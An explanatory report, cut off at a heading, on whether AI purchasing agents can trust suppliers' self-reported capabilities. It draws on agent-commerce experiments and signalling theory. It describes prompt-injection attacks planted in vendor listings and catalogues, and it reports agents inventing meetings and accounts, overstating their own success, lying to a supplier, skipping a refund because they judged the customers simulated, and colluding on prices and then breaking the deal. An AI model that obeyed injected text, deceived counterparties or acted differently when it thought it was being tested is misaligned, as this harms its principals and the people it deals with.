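# Can AI agents that act in the physical world safely rely on what suppliers, tools and other agents say they can do?

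## What self-reported capability means when an AI agent buys something

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal, using tools such as web search, email and payment. It plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. The agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. The counterparty is the firm, person or other AI agent on the other side of a deal.

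Some companies already let agents do part of their buying. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the software firm Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though the suppliers' negotiators are still human. *Flowr* (2026), a paper on supermarket supply chains, describes an agent that weighs suppliers' lead times, minimum order quantities, past prices and delivery record, then drafts purchase orders for a person to approve. The startup Andon Labs went further in April 2026, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). It put an agent built on Google's Gemini model in charge of a café in Stockholm, where the agent opened accounts with wholesalers and ordered the stock itself.

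An AI agent that buys something has to judge firms it has never dealt with, and much of its information comes from those firms. A self-reported capability is a party's own statement, unconfirmed by anyone else, of what it can do, how well and by when. Verification means getting evidence for a claim from a source the claimant does not control. One form of such evidence is an attestation, a signed statement by a third party that it tested or confirmed the claim. Verification takes time and money, so no buyer verifies everything, and an agent needs to know which statements it can act on without verifying them.

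### One purchase, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small equipment maker needs 500 machined aluminium brackets, and its agent finds a workshop that nobody at the company has heard of. The workshop charges 20,000 euros for the order, payable in advance. It says that it holds a tolerance of 0.05 mm, meaning that the brackets' dimensions will be within 0.05 mm of those on the drawing. It also says that it is certified under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, and that it delivers in three weeks.

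| Step | What happens | Claims that come in | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent looks for workshops that machine aluminium | Website copy, directory entries | None |
| Enquiry | It emails the drawing and asks for a quote | 0.05 mm, ISO 9001, three weeks | None, unless the email itself contains a promise |
| Comparison | It sets the quotes side by side and picks one | The agent's own summary of the quotes | None |
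| Order | It sends a purchase order | The workshop's confirmation | The company now has to buy |
| Payment | It transfers 20,000 euros | The bank details on the invoice | The money is hard to get back |
| Receipt | An employee opens the crate and measures | The delivery note | Accepting the goods without complaint can weaken a later claim |

A commitment is an act that binds the principal or is hard to undo, such as an order, a payment, a signature or a promise. The law will generally treat the agent's order as the company's own. In the bracket purchase, the agent receives all the claims about quality before it orders, but the first hard evidence comes when the brackets arrive, and by then the workshop already has the money. Escrow reduces this risk because a third party holds the 20,000 euros and releases them only under agreed conditions. A mandate is a recorded limit on what the agent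 may commit the principal to, by amount, item, counterparty or time.

Experiments with buying agents have differed in the point at which a purchase becomes a commitment. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial, a version of the company's Claude model ran a small office shop. The agent had web search, a notebook and an email tool for writing to wholesalers, though Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, secretly played the wholesaler. People did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase the agent could compare suppliers in a browser but had no payment interface, so a person saw each purchase before any money moved.

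Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) removed that check. Agents for 69 employees traded the employees' belongings over a chat channel and closed 186 deals, worth just over 4,000 dollars, without asking anyone to sign off. The owners then met and swapped the goods. Anthropic said it does not think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

### Whose statements the agent relies on

In the bracket purchase, self-reports come from other software as well as from the workshop. The workshop may have its own sales agent, and the buyer's agent may call a supplier-rating service or a freight calculator. Software of this kind comes with a description of what it can do. For an agent, this is an agent card, a machine-readable file that lists the agent's skills for other agents under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. For a tool, it is a tool description, the text from which an agent learns what the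 tool does and how to call it, for example under the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Whoever offers the software usually writes the description.

The third source is the buying agent itself, which is easy to overlook because it works for the principal. When it tells the equipment maker that it compared six quotes and that the workshop meets the specification, that is also a self-report. Such reports tend to be too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated how likely they were to have succeeded at tasks they had just finished. In the worst case, a Gemini model estimated a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. Telling agents to look for bugs when reviewing their work tended to give the best estimates, but some overconfidence remained.

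*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about which tasks it could do, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. The more useful finding for a buyer is that the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates of success, and their poor decisions came from errors in those estimates. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both papers, so the size of the gap between claimed and actual ability may have changed.

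Sometimes the agent's report has no basis at all. Anthropic recounts that the agent in the first phase of *Project Vend*, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also said it had discussed restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked, and had gone in person to the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons to sign a contract. In the bracket purchase, the agent might similarly write in its summary that it had confirmed the delivery date by phone. The principal can check that against a call log if there is one. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, gives an example of how such errors affect later steps, in which an invented stock figure leads to orders that are far too large or too small.

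### Five questions about one email

Suppose the agent has received the workshop's reply. Deciding whether to believe it means answering five questions, but people and the systems they build often answer one and assume the rest are settled.

An email that claims to be from a real workshop may come from an impostor who registered a domain one letter away from the workshop's. A list of approved suppliers helps an agent avoid impostors. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper on rule-checking for agents, describes an illustrative scenario in which an agent is about to contact a firm that isn't on such a list, and the check redirects it to the nearest approved one. However, a firm on the list may still be unable to hold a tolerance of 0.05 mm.

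A message is genuine if the stated sender wrote it exactly as it arrived. Even when the workshop is real, an intruder in its mailbox may have changed the bank details on the invoice.

Verifying who made a claim does not establish whether it is true. Anthropic reports that in the second phase of *Project Vend*, a staff member told the shop's agent that their entire part of the organisation had voted for a certain name for the agent's new "CEO", another AI agent. The staff member offered no evidence, but the agent accepted the claim. Nothing in the account suggests an impostor or a forged message, so an identity check would not have caught the unsupported claim.

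*Is it still true?* *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a test built around this trap. An agent has to choose among four suppliers for one purchase order, and it sees eight quotes in random order. Four are the suppliers' current approved quotes. Two are superseded quotes with higher prices and shorter lead times, one is a draft with a lower price, and one is an approved quote for a different purchase. The agent must pick the supplier with the lowest landed cost among those that can deliver in time, where

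landed cost = quantity × unit price + shipping charge.

The arithmetic is simple, and the main risk is using figures from the wrong document. An old quote can understate a supplier's delivery time, and the draft can understate a supplier's price.

*Does it fit this job?* The quote for a different purchase fails this test, and any claim in the workshop's email can fail it too. The workshop may hold a 0.05 mm tolerance on small solid parts but not on a thin bracket that flexes under the cutter. ISO 9001 covers how a firm runs its processes, so a valid certificate doesn't show that the workshop can meet the tolerance. "Three weeks" may run from the order, from the payment or from the customer's approval of a first sample. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem between software agents, where a field labelled "deadline" can mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver. They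 call this a silent failure because each side carries on with its own reading. In *Project Deal*, one participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which could happen even if the seller described it accurately.

### Lies, optimism and old information

A false claim about tolerance can arise in different ways. The workshop may know that its machine holds only 0.1 mm but write 0.05 mm to win the order. Reid and colleagues discuss this under the game-theory term "cheap talk", where an agent misstates its position to secure an agreement, for instance by claiming to have finished a job when it has not.

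Or the workshop may have hit 0.05 mm on a batch of ten and sincerely expect to do the same on 500. The shop agent in *Project Vend* made a similar mistake in the first phase, when it responded to product requests by quoting prices that were too low and delivery times that were too short. Anthropic then prompted it to double-check both with its research tools before replying, and its quotes became more realistic, with higher prices and longer waits. An instruction to check was enough to improve the quotes, which suggests that much of the problem was carelessness about evidence.

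The claim may also be out of date. Since the supplier last updated its website, the machine may have worn, the best machinist may have left or the certificate may have lapsed.

The equipment maker loses the same money whether the workshop lied, was too optimistic or gave old information, but the remedies differ. A penalty clause may deter a liar but does much less to deter an optimist, who expects never to pay the penalty. Asking for measurements from a recent batch will often reveal an optimist's mistake, since the optimist has no reason to fake them, but a liar may invent the figures. The simplest way to catch old information is to ask for its date. An agent that only tries to judge whether the workshop seems honest will therefore miss many of the false claims it meets.

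### What "safely" means

Relying on a claim is safe when the expected loss is acceptable to the principal, the worst case is bearable, and errors show up while they can still be undone. All three conditions must hold.

The expected loss follows the usual definition of risk, which IMDA gives as a function of likelihood and impact. If, for illustration, there is a 5% chance that the workshop delivers nothing usable and keeps the money, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 euros. A buyer who saves more than that by choosing this workshop comes out ahead on average, but that average only helps a buyer who can absorb the loss when an order fails. A manufacturer that places hundreds of such orders can absorb one failure, while a firm with 15,000 euros in the bank may not survive it, particularly if the missing brackets also hold up a machine that its own customer is waiting for.

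Spending limits tend not to address the condition that errors surface in time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that may reorder supplies up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A vendor's catalogue page includes an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. If each order was at the limit, the overcharge was about 8,300 rupees an order, or about 333,000 in all. No single order would have alarmed anyone, but a weekly comparison with market prices would have cut the total overcharge to roughly a quarter.

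The usual safeguard for large single orders is to have a person approve them before the agent commits. In another scenario from *Think Before You Act*, an agent wants to place a 45,000-dollar order with an approved supplier. The system classes the order as irreversible and above a 10,000-dollar threshold, so it stops and sends the order to the supply chain manager. The same rule would send the bracket order to a person before payment. This is sensible, but if the manager sees only the agent's summary of the workshop's email, the approval adds no evidence that the workshop's claims about the brackets are true. IMDA also warns that people who have to approve things continuously grow tired of the alerts and start to trust the machine.

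### What changes when the goods are physical

An agent can read everything a supplier sends and still not know what is in the crate, or even in its own principal's building. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that, during the first week of stock-taking at the café, the agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

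Landymore also reports an order of 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed such orders to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When earlier orders drop out of the window, the agent can no longer take them into account. None of these mistakes required a dishonest wholesaler, and it took people on site to notice them. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup.

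The delay in finding errors makes this worse. Reid and colleagues note that agents do well at programming partly because a computer can check the output and errors show up quickly. Tests can catch a faulty program within minutes, but the agent won't learn that a bracket is faulty until an employee measures it three weeks after the payment. By then the agent may have placed a repeat order because the workshop's emails were prompt and friendly.

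A purchase also has no earlier version to restore. A programmer can usually undo a bad change alone, but a buyer has made a commitment to another organisation. Reid and colleagues call such a commitment irreversible across the boundary, meaning that the buyer can get out of it only with the other side's cooperation, through a dispute procedure in the contract or through the courts, all of which move at human speed. Even a cooperative supplier can do little about custom parts, because nobody else can use 500 brackets cut to one company's drawing.

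Most experience with agents so far comes from work where self-reported capability hardly matters. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify almost a million actions that agents took through its public interface. Nearly half were software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample overweights programming, which takes many small steps, and the labels are a model's estimates. Even so, an advance payment to an unfamiliar workshop would count as irreversible, and an agent's good record on reversible actions is weak evidence of how it will handle such a payment.

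## What AI agents have done with suppliers' false claims

Researchers have let AI agents buy from sellers who lie, mostly in simulations, where nobody loses real money and the researchers know which claims are false. One real-world case is the café in Stockholm, which bought from real companies.

### Fake awards and hidden instructions

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market with AI agents acting for both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent had a shopping request, such as crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. Each business's agent answered questions and made offers. One version of the market had Mexican restaurants and another had contractors. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses.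 The researchers ran each experiment five times.

An order succeeded only if it included every item and amenity the customer wanted. The customer's gain from a purchase was

utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 for a complete match and 0 for anything less, and value is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, an agent that found a complete match for $18 gained 40 − 18 = $22. An agent that paid $18 at a restaurant without the live music lost the whole $18.

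Agents that asked honest businesses about themselves did well. With ordinary keyword search, the stronger proprietary models beat a simple rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, without any information about amenities. When agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Relying on self-reports worked in this market because the sellers had information the buyers needed and gave it truthfully.

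The researchers then let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some descriptions claimed fake honours, such as a Michelin Guide listing and a James Beard award nomination. Others claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted invented praise, and still others warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two versions used prompt injection, which is text that imitates an instruction from the system running the agent. The milder one told agents to always choose the restaurant. The stronger one announced an emergency in which health officials had closed one rival and the FBI was investigating the others.

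Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most tactics, with average payments to manipulators typically below 1.0 on a scale up to 3.0. Gemini was weaker against the stronger prompt injection, averaging 1.6 in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Under prompt injection, these three models often sent all their payments to the manipulator. The two small models also paid more to businesses that faked credentials or popularity.

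Qwen3-14B paid manipulators very little, but it often failed to pay anyone, so a low payment figure doesn't always mean that a model detected the lie.

The test was also easy in one respect. Only items, amenities and price affected the score, so an agent that followed its instructions could ignore a Michelin listing. A buyer of brackets has to consider a workshop's claim to hold a tolerance of 0.05 mm, because that claim is the reason for considering the workshop. The manipulative descriptions did not misstate menus, prices or amenities, so the results show little about how agents handle false claims about what they need to buy.

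The researchers also didn't compare fake awards with genuine ones. Sonnet 4.5 may have noticed that nothing supported the Michelin claim, or it may disregard all awards. Which of these is true doesn't matter to someone ordering flautas, but an agent that gives a valid ISO 9001 certificate as little weight as a forged one ignores useful evidence and will pass over good suppliers.

### Why taking the first offer is a problem

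Agents that resisted manipulation did not necessarily compare suppliers. In the same market, Bansal and colleagues found that agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. They estimated that answering first gave a supplier a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted fake credentials, chose the first offer every time under some conditions, as did GPT-4o.

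The order of the search results mattered much less. Given three identical businesses, the leading models chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B, however, picked the last one listed 57.1% of the time in the restaurant market and 66.7% in the contractor market.

An agent that takes the first offer that meets the customer's requirements never compares sellers' claims, which is often the easiest way to notice that something is odd. Suppose the equipment maker's agent writes to three workshops. One replies within a minute and promises a tolerance of 0.05 mm in three weeks. The next day, another asks for five weeks because thin brackets flex under the cutter, and a third offers only 0.1 mm unless the customer pays for extra finishing. The later replies don't prove that the first workshop is wrong, but they are a good reason to ask how it will hold the tolerance. An agent with a strong first-offer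 bias would have placed the order before seeing them.

Speed may also favour bad claims. A workshop that says yes to everything can answer at once, while a careful one has to study the drawing first. If buyers' agents reward the fastest reply, sellers have a reason to answer before they know whether the answer is true. Bansal and colleagues similarly expect businesses to gain more from replying faster than from improving quality or price.

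Longer lists of suppliers made the results worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' combined gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the listed businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its choices. The researchers suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the agent's context and make a poor offer more likely to arrive early, when the agent is most inclined to accept it.

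They also think this effect may come partly from how they built the market. The agents ran on a simple design and could not learn from earlier purchases. All the models date from 2025 or before, so a newer agent may wait longer before ordering. Either way, a company can forbid its agent to order until it has three quotes or until a set date. Software can enforce that rule without judging anyone's honesty. The agent may still not read the later quotes fairly, which the company can test by giving it the same quotes in a different order.

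### A simulated year with dishonest wholesalers

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an agent loses money when it believes the wrong supplier. The agent runs a simulated vending machine for 365 days, over about 2,000 turns. It searches the internet for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, pays them, restocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go bankrupt. Deliveries may arrive late or not at all, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

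AI agents earn far less, though they are improving. In his mid-2026 talk *Vending-Bench*, Lukas Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs (not the Hanna Petersson who explained the café's glove order), ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. One of his charts shows the best Western models' balances rising by about $800 a month. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Those agents ran competing machines, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with a result for one machine on its own.

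The final balance depends on many skills, and an agent can lose money through bad pricing without believing a lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing two Claude models. It reports that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a "membership". A membership fee is a bad kind of prepayment because it buys the chance to order without obliging the seller to deliver any goods. Opus 4.7 also bargained better, talking suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

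The thirty-fold ratio should be treated with some caution because it depends heavily on how little Opus 4.7 sent to the fraudulent suppliers. With a handful of runs per model, one payment of $9,000 could account for much of it. It is easier to trust the finding that Opus 4.8 sent them more, since Opus 4.8 also overpaid honest suppliers, set its own prices too high and often left the machine mostly empty.

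Andon Labs suspects that memory explains part of the decline. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7. It therefore filled its context window more than twice as often, and each time it had to compress its history into a shorter summary. If that summary leaves out a missing delivery, the agent may well pay the same wholesaler again. At a lower reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 did much better but still trailed Opus 4.7.

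Training may explain the rest. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, Anthropic dropped a training component used for Opus 4.7, which covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, after finding that it contributed to misbehaviour. Petersson also points to this change. If he is right, the training that helped the model deal with dishonest counterparties also made its own conduct worse. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 no longer showed its predecessors' deceptive behaviour, so a company that switches to a more honest buying agent could get one that is easier to cheat.

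Claude Fable 5 doesn't fit that trade-off neatly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about a rival's quote. Fable 5 still finished below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. Its results barely changed with the setting, so a shortage of memory is a less convincing explanation for them. Poor results alone also don't show that Fable 5 trusted fraudulent suppliers.

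Opus 4.8 is also less resistant than an earlier model to attacks when it operates a computer, according to its system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the card for not dealing with this adequately. A company that replaces the model behind its buying agent should therefore repeat its tests with dishonest suppliers, even if the new model is better at most other things.

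Another weakness of simulations is that models often recognise them. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated. An agent that recognises a simulation could be careless with its money, since paying a doubtful wholesaler hurts nobody. It could also be unusually suspicious, because tests tend to contain tricks. It could therefore lose more or less to simulated frauds than it would to real ones.

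### The café's purchases and losses

The café in Stockholm did not have this problem, because its suppliers and money were real. The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, spent about $15,000 with suppliers in roughly two months and took in about $9,000, according to an Andon Labs post that Petersson showed in his talk. Andon Labs wrote that the agent had ordered too much and was "easy to fool".

The $6,000 loss leaves out fixed costs. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a reporter's account of a June visit, describes a screen in the café showing 18,486 kronor left from a starting stake of 300,000, a fall of about $26,000 in under three months. The dates don't match exactly, but purchases not covered by the café's earnings seem to explain less than a quarter of that fall. Wages, rent and equipment presumably account for much of the rest.

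Few of the café's known mistakes began with a false statement, so even the $6,000 does not measure how readily an agent acts on false statements without checking them.

| What happened | False claim? | Likely cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove | None reported | The agent did not take the equipment into account | Willison |
| 3,000 gloves and 6,000 napkins | None reported | Earlier orders had dropped out of the context window | Futurism |
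| Too much bread on some days, too late an order on others | None reported | Poor stock planning | Futurism |
| A delivery at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key or door code | None reported | The agent did not work out how the driver would get in | Nextgov |
| A 99% discount for a customer | Yes, by the customer | The agent accepted the claim as it stood | Petersson |

In the clearest case of credulity, a customer emailed to say that they had been given 99% off and asked how to apply the discount. The agent welcomed the news and explained that a barista could enter it at the till. An agent that accepts a customer's claim so readily might as easily accept a supplier's claim that the price had gone up or that an old invoice was still unpaid. The agent's instructions may have contributed. Andon Labs had told it to run the café at a profit but also to be friendly and easygoing, according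 to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026).

The two kinds of mistake need different remedies. A stock list that the agent had to read before each order would have prevented the second delivery of gloves, and a list of the kitchen's equipment might have prevented the egg order. Neither list would have prevented the discount, because the agent needed a record of who had received one. A company that sees only its total loss can easily choose the wrong remedy.

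Real orders were also hard to take back. Willison, citing Andon Labs, reports that when the agent noticed a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. He objects that this wastes the time of people who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

### What changed when GPT-5.5 took over

Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, partly because of the discount. The café's results, which still exclude fixed costs, then improved modestly. Petersson says the new model is much harder to manipulate, but he warns that the café is too messy for a clean comparison.

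There are several reasons to take that warning seriously. On his chart, Gemini's losses include a steep drop in mid-April, around the time the café opened. GPT-5.5 took over a café that was already equipped and probably still had plenty of napkins. Newspaper stories had made demand unusual while Gemini ran the café. Andon Labs also changed the model after a bad period, when a business often recovers somewhat whoever runs it.

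An agent can also improve its cash position by buying less, though the savings appear in the accounts sooner than the effect of customers who stop coming. The barista told Nextgov that the agent now double-checked the stock down to the box, which may reduce over-ordering. On the day of the visit, however, most of the menu was unavailable, and the agent had ordered no cinnamon buns.

Petersson's team makes such comparisons fairer by copying a real business, including the agent's full history, and continuing from that moment in simulation. The team can then put different models through the same event many times, and in the first few turns the models seem unable to tell that anything has changed. The team replayed a listener's request for a Nazi marching song at an AI-run radio station 25 times per model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half,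 while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. The method would also work well for testing responses to suppliers' claims, although the radio request didn't involve anyone's honesty. For example, researchers could copy the café on the morning a doubtful invoice arrives and count how often each model pays it.

### From crude lies to plausible ones

Newer models generally resist crude deception better, though Opus 4.8 is a clear exception. Fake system messages that diverted GPT-4o's payments had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, and the café's customers found GPT-5.5 much harder to talk into things than Gemini. A model can learn to recognise crude lies by features such as capital letters, false emergencies and orders addressed to the agent. The false claim in the bracket purchase would be an ordinary number in a polite email from a real firm charging a normal price, with none of these features.

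Agents in these experiments have faced far fewer claims of that kind. The membership offers from fraudulent wholesalers in Vending-Bench 2 come closest, because they can look like normal business. A leading model of 2026 lost thousands of simulated dollars to one of these wholesalers. Promises between agents can be just as plausible. In the contest that Vending Times describes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Any agent that had relied on that promise when setting its own prices would have lost sales, though such a deal would be illegal between real firms in most countries.

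An agent that refuses a plausible claim may lose a good deal, because the claim may be true. At the café, an influencer who claimed 17,000 followers offered advertising in return for something free, and GPT-5.5 refused outright. Petersson thought the offer might have been worth accepting, since the café would have given up very little. GPT-5.5 could have looked at the influencer's profile to see whether the number was roughly right, although this would not have shown whether the followers were real or likely to buy coffee. Gemini, by contrast, accepted a discount that it should have checked.

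A better test would mix true and false claims about things that matter to the order. Some workshops would be able to hold a 0.05 mm tolerance and others would falsely claim to in equally good emails. The agent could pay for a sample or call a previous customer to check. The score would have to count good suppliers wrongly rejected as well as money lost to bad ones. Otherwise the safest strategy would be to buy nothing, and Qwen3-14B would wrongly appear to be a careful buyer.

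## How much an unchecked claim is worth and when a check pays

When a supplier says "yes", an agent needs to know how likely the claim is to be true and how likely it must be for the order to be worth placing. The example below calculates both for the bracket purchase, using probabilities and euro amounts assumed for illustration.

### What a "yes" adds

Suppose 60% of the workshops the agent might find are capable, meaning they can hold a tolerance of 0.05 mm on all 500 brackets and deliver them on time. When a buyer asks if they can do the job, 98% of the capable workshops say yes, but 80% of the incapable ones also say yes, some because they are lying and some because they are too optimistic.

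Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of capable workshops that would produce the evidence, divided by the share of incapable ones that would. For a "yes", it is 0.98 ÷ 0.80 = 1.225. A probability of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and multiplying these by the ratio gives about 1.84. That is a probability of 1.84 ÷ 2.84, or 65%, so the "yes" raises the probability by only five percentage points.

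Better evidence moves the probability much further. The table adds each piece of evidence to the ones above it.

| Evidence (all figures assumed) | Capable workshops that produce it | Incapable workshops that produce it | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 60% |
| The workshop says yes | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 65% |
| The issuer confirms the ISO 9001 certificate | 70% | 15% | 4.7 | 90% |
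| A trial part measures within tolerance | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 99% |

ISO 9001 doesn't test tolerances, so the certificate is useful evidence here only if, as assumed, capable workshops hold it far more often than incapable ones. If half the incapable workshops held one, the certificate would raise the probability that a workshop is capable from 65% to only 72%.

A "yes" is such weak evidence because of the 80% in the table, which may look too high. *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, at least shows that sellers do say yes to impossible requests. Undercover investigators set up a fictitious company and asked for quotes on military-grade electronic parts on two internet platforms. Some of the part numbers did not correspond to any real part, but requests for them still drew 40 responses. The investigators placed four orders for these nonexistent parts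 and received four parts. They also bought 12 parts under genuine part numbers, and a testing laboratory classed all 12 as suspected counterfeits.

The investigation doesn't provide a replacement for the 80% figure because it doesn't report how many vendors saw the impossible requests and didn't respond. GAO also warns that its sample can't support conclusions about the wider market.

### Several sources with one origin

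Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent among capable workshops and among incapable ones. For the last two rows of the table, this assumes that an incapable workshop with a certificate is no more likely than one without to make a good trial part. That may be wrong, since a certified workshop is probably better run. If 25% of incapable but certified workshops could make one good part, the final probability would fall only from 99% to 97%.

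The error is much larger when sources copy each other. Suppose the agent finds the 0.05 mm figure in a trade directory, on a marketplace profile and in a rating service's summary, and treats them as three independent confirmations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 1.84 × 3 × 3 × 3, or about 50, and the probability 98%. But if all three copied the figure from the workshop's website, they would show it whether or not it was true. Their combined ratio is then 1 and the probability is still 65%, so the agent estimates a 2% risk that the figure is false when the risk is 35%.

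Companies with different names aren't necessarily independent either. Two of the vendors that sold parts to GAO gave identical payment contacts. The investigators note that this could have an innocent explanation, such as a shared accountant, or that the same people might be posing as several firms. A buyer who treated one vendor's claim as confirming the other's might have had only one source.

Asking several AI models to assess the same website has a similar weakness. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that agents that share training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so a majority can be confidently wrong together. It helps to find out how each source learned the figure. If a source can't say, it is safest to assume that it read the supplier's website.

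### Why assurances carry so little information

Cheap talk, meaning any message that is free to send and binds nobody, can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows this with a job applicant called Sally. An employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and only Sally knows her ability. In the first example, she would be bored in the easy job if able and overwhelmed in the demanding one if not, so she has no reason to lie and the employer can just ask her. In the second, she is better off in the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more and nobody monitors the work closely. She would then claim high ability in either case, and the employer learns nothing by asking.

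A workshop that receives 20,000 euros in advance is in much the same position as Sally in the second example. Taken strictly, the theory implies a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The bracket example uses a ratio of 1.2 to allow for some honest refusals, and Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less than game theory suggests.

Most business falls between the two examples. A workshop may want to appear somewhat better than it is, but not want a job it is sure to fail. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in such cases the sender reveals only a broad range containing the truth, and that communication can be more informative the closer the two sides' interests are.

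A simple version, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course, shows how this works. Ability runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the workshop wants the buyer to think its ability is higher than the truth by an amount b. If there are only two messages, "low" and "high", the workshop will use them honestly when the dividing line is at

cut-off = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. A buyer who hears "low" then estimates 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "high" estimates 0.65. A workshop at exactly 0.3 would like the buyer to think 0.4, which is midway between the two estimates, so it gains nothing by switching. For any workshop below the cut-off, "high" exaggerates too much. Once b reaches 0.25, the lower range disappears and no message is informative. A workshop with a modest incentive to exaggerate may be more honest in a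 vague statement like "this is fairly easy for us" than in an exact figure like "0.05 mm", even though the exact figure sounds more credible.

False claims also affect which sellers remain in the market. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, owners keep any car with a quality above 1, so the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5. A buyer values such a car at 0.75 and won't pay 1. At every price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

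Real markets rarely collapse like this, partly because buyers can usually learn something about quality. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that help. Mittal applies Akerlof's model to AI agents that advertise their skills to each other. The model gives a reason to doubt the starting figure of 60% in the bracket calculation. Workshops that can hold a tight tolerance tend to have better machines and spend more on inspection. If buying agents can't tell them apart from the rest and choose the lowest quote, capable workshops lose orders and may stop quoting for this kind of work. If the share of capable workshops falls to 30%, a "yes" raises the probability that a workshop is capable to only 34%.

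An agent that sorts quotes by price can have this problem even in a healthy market, because workshops that have underestimated the job may be overrepresented among the cheapest quotes. GAO's investigators chose among the lowest-priced offers, and none of their 16 purchases was genuine.

### When a message costs something to send

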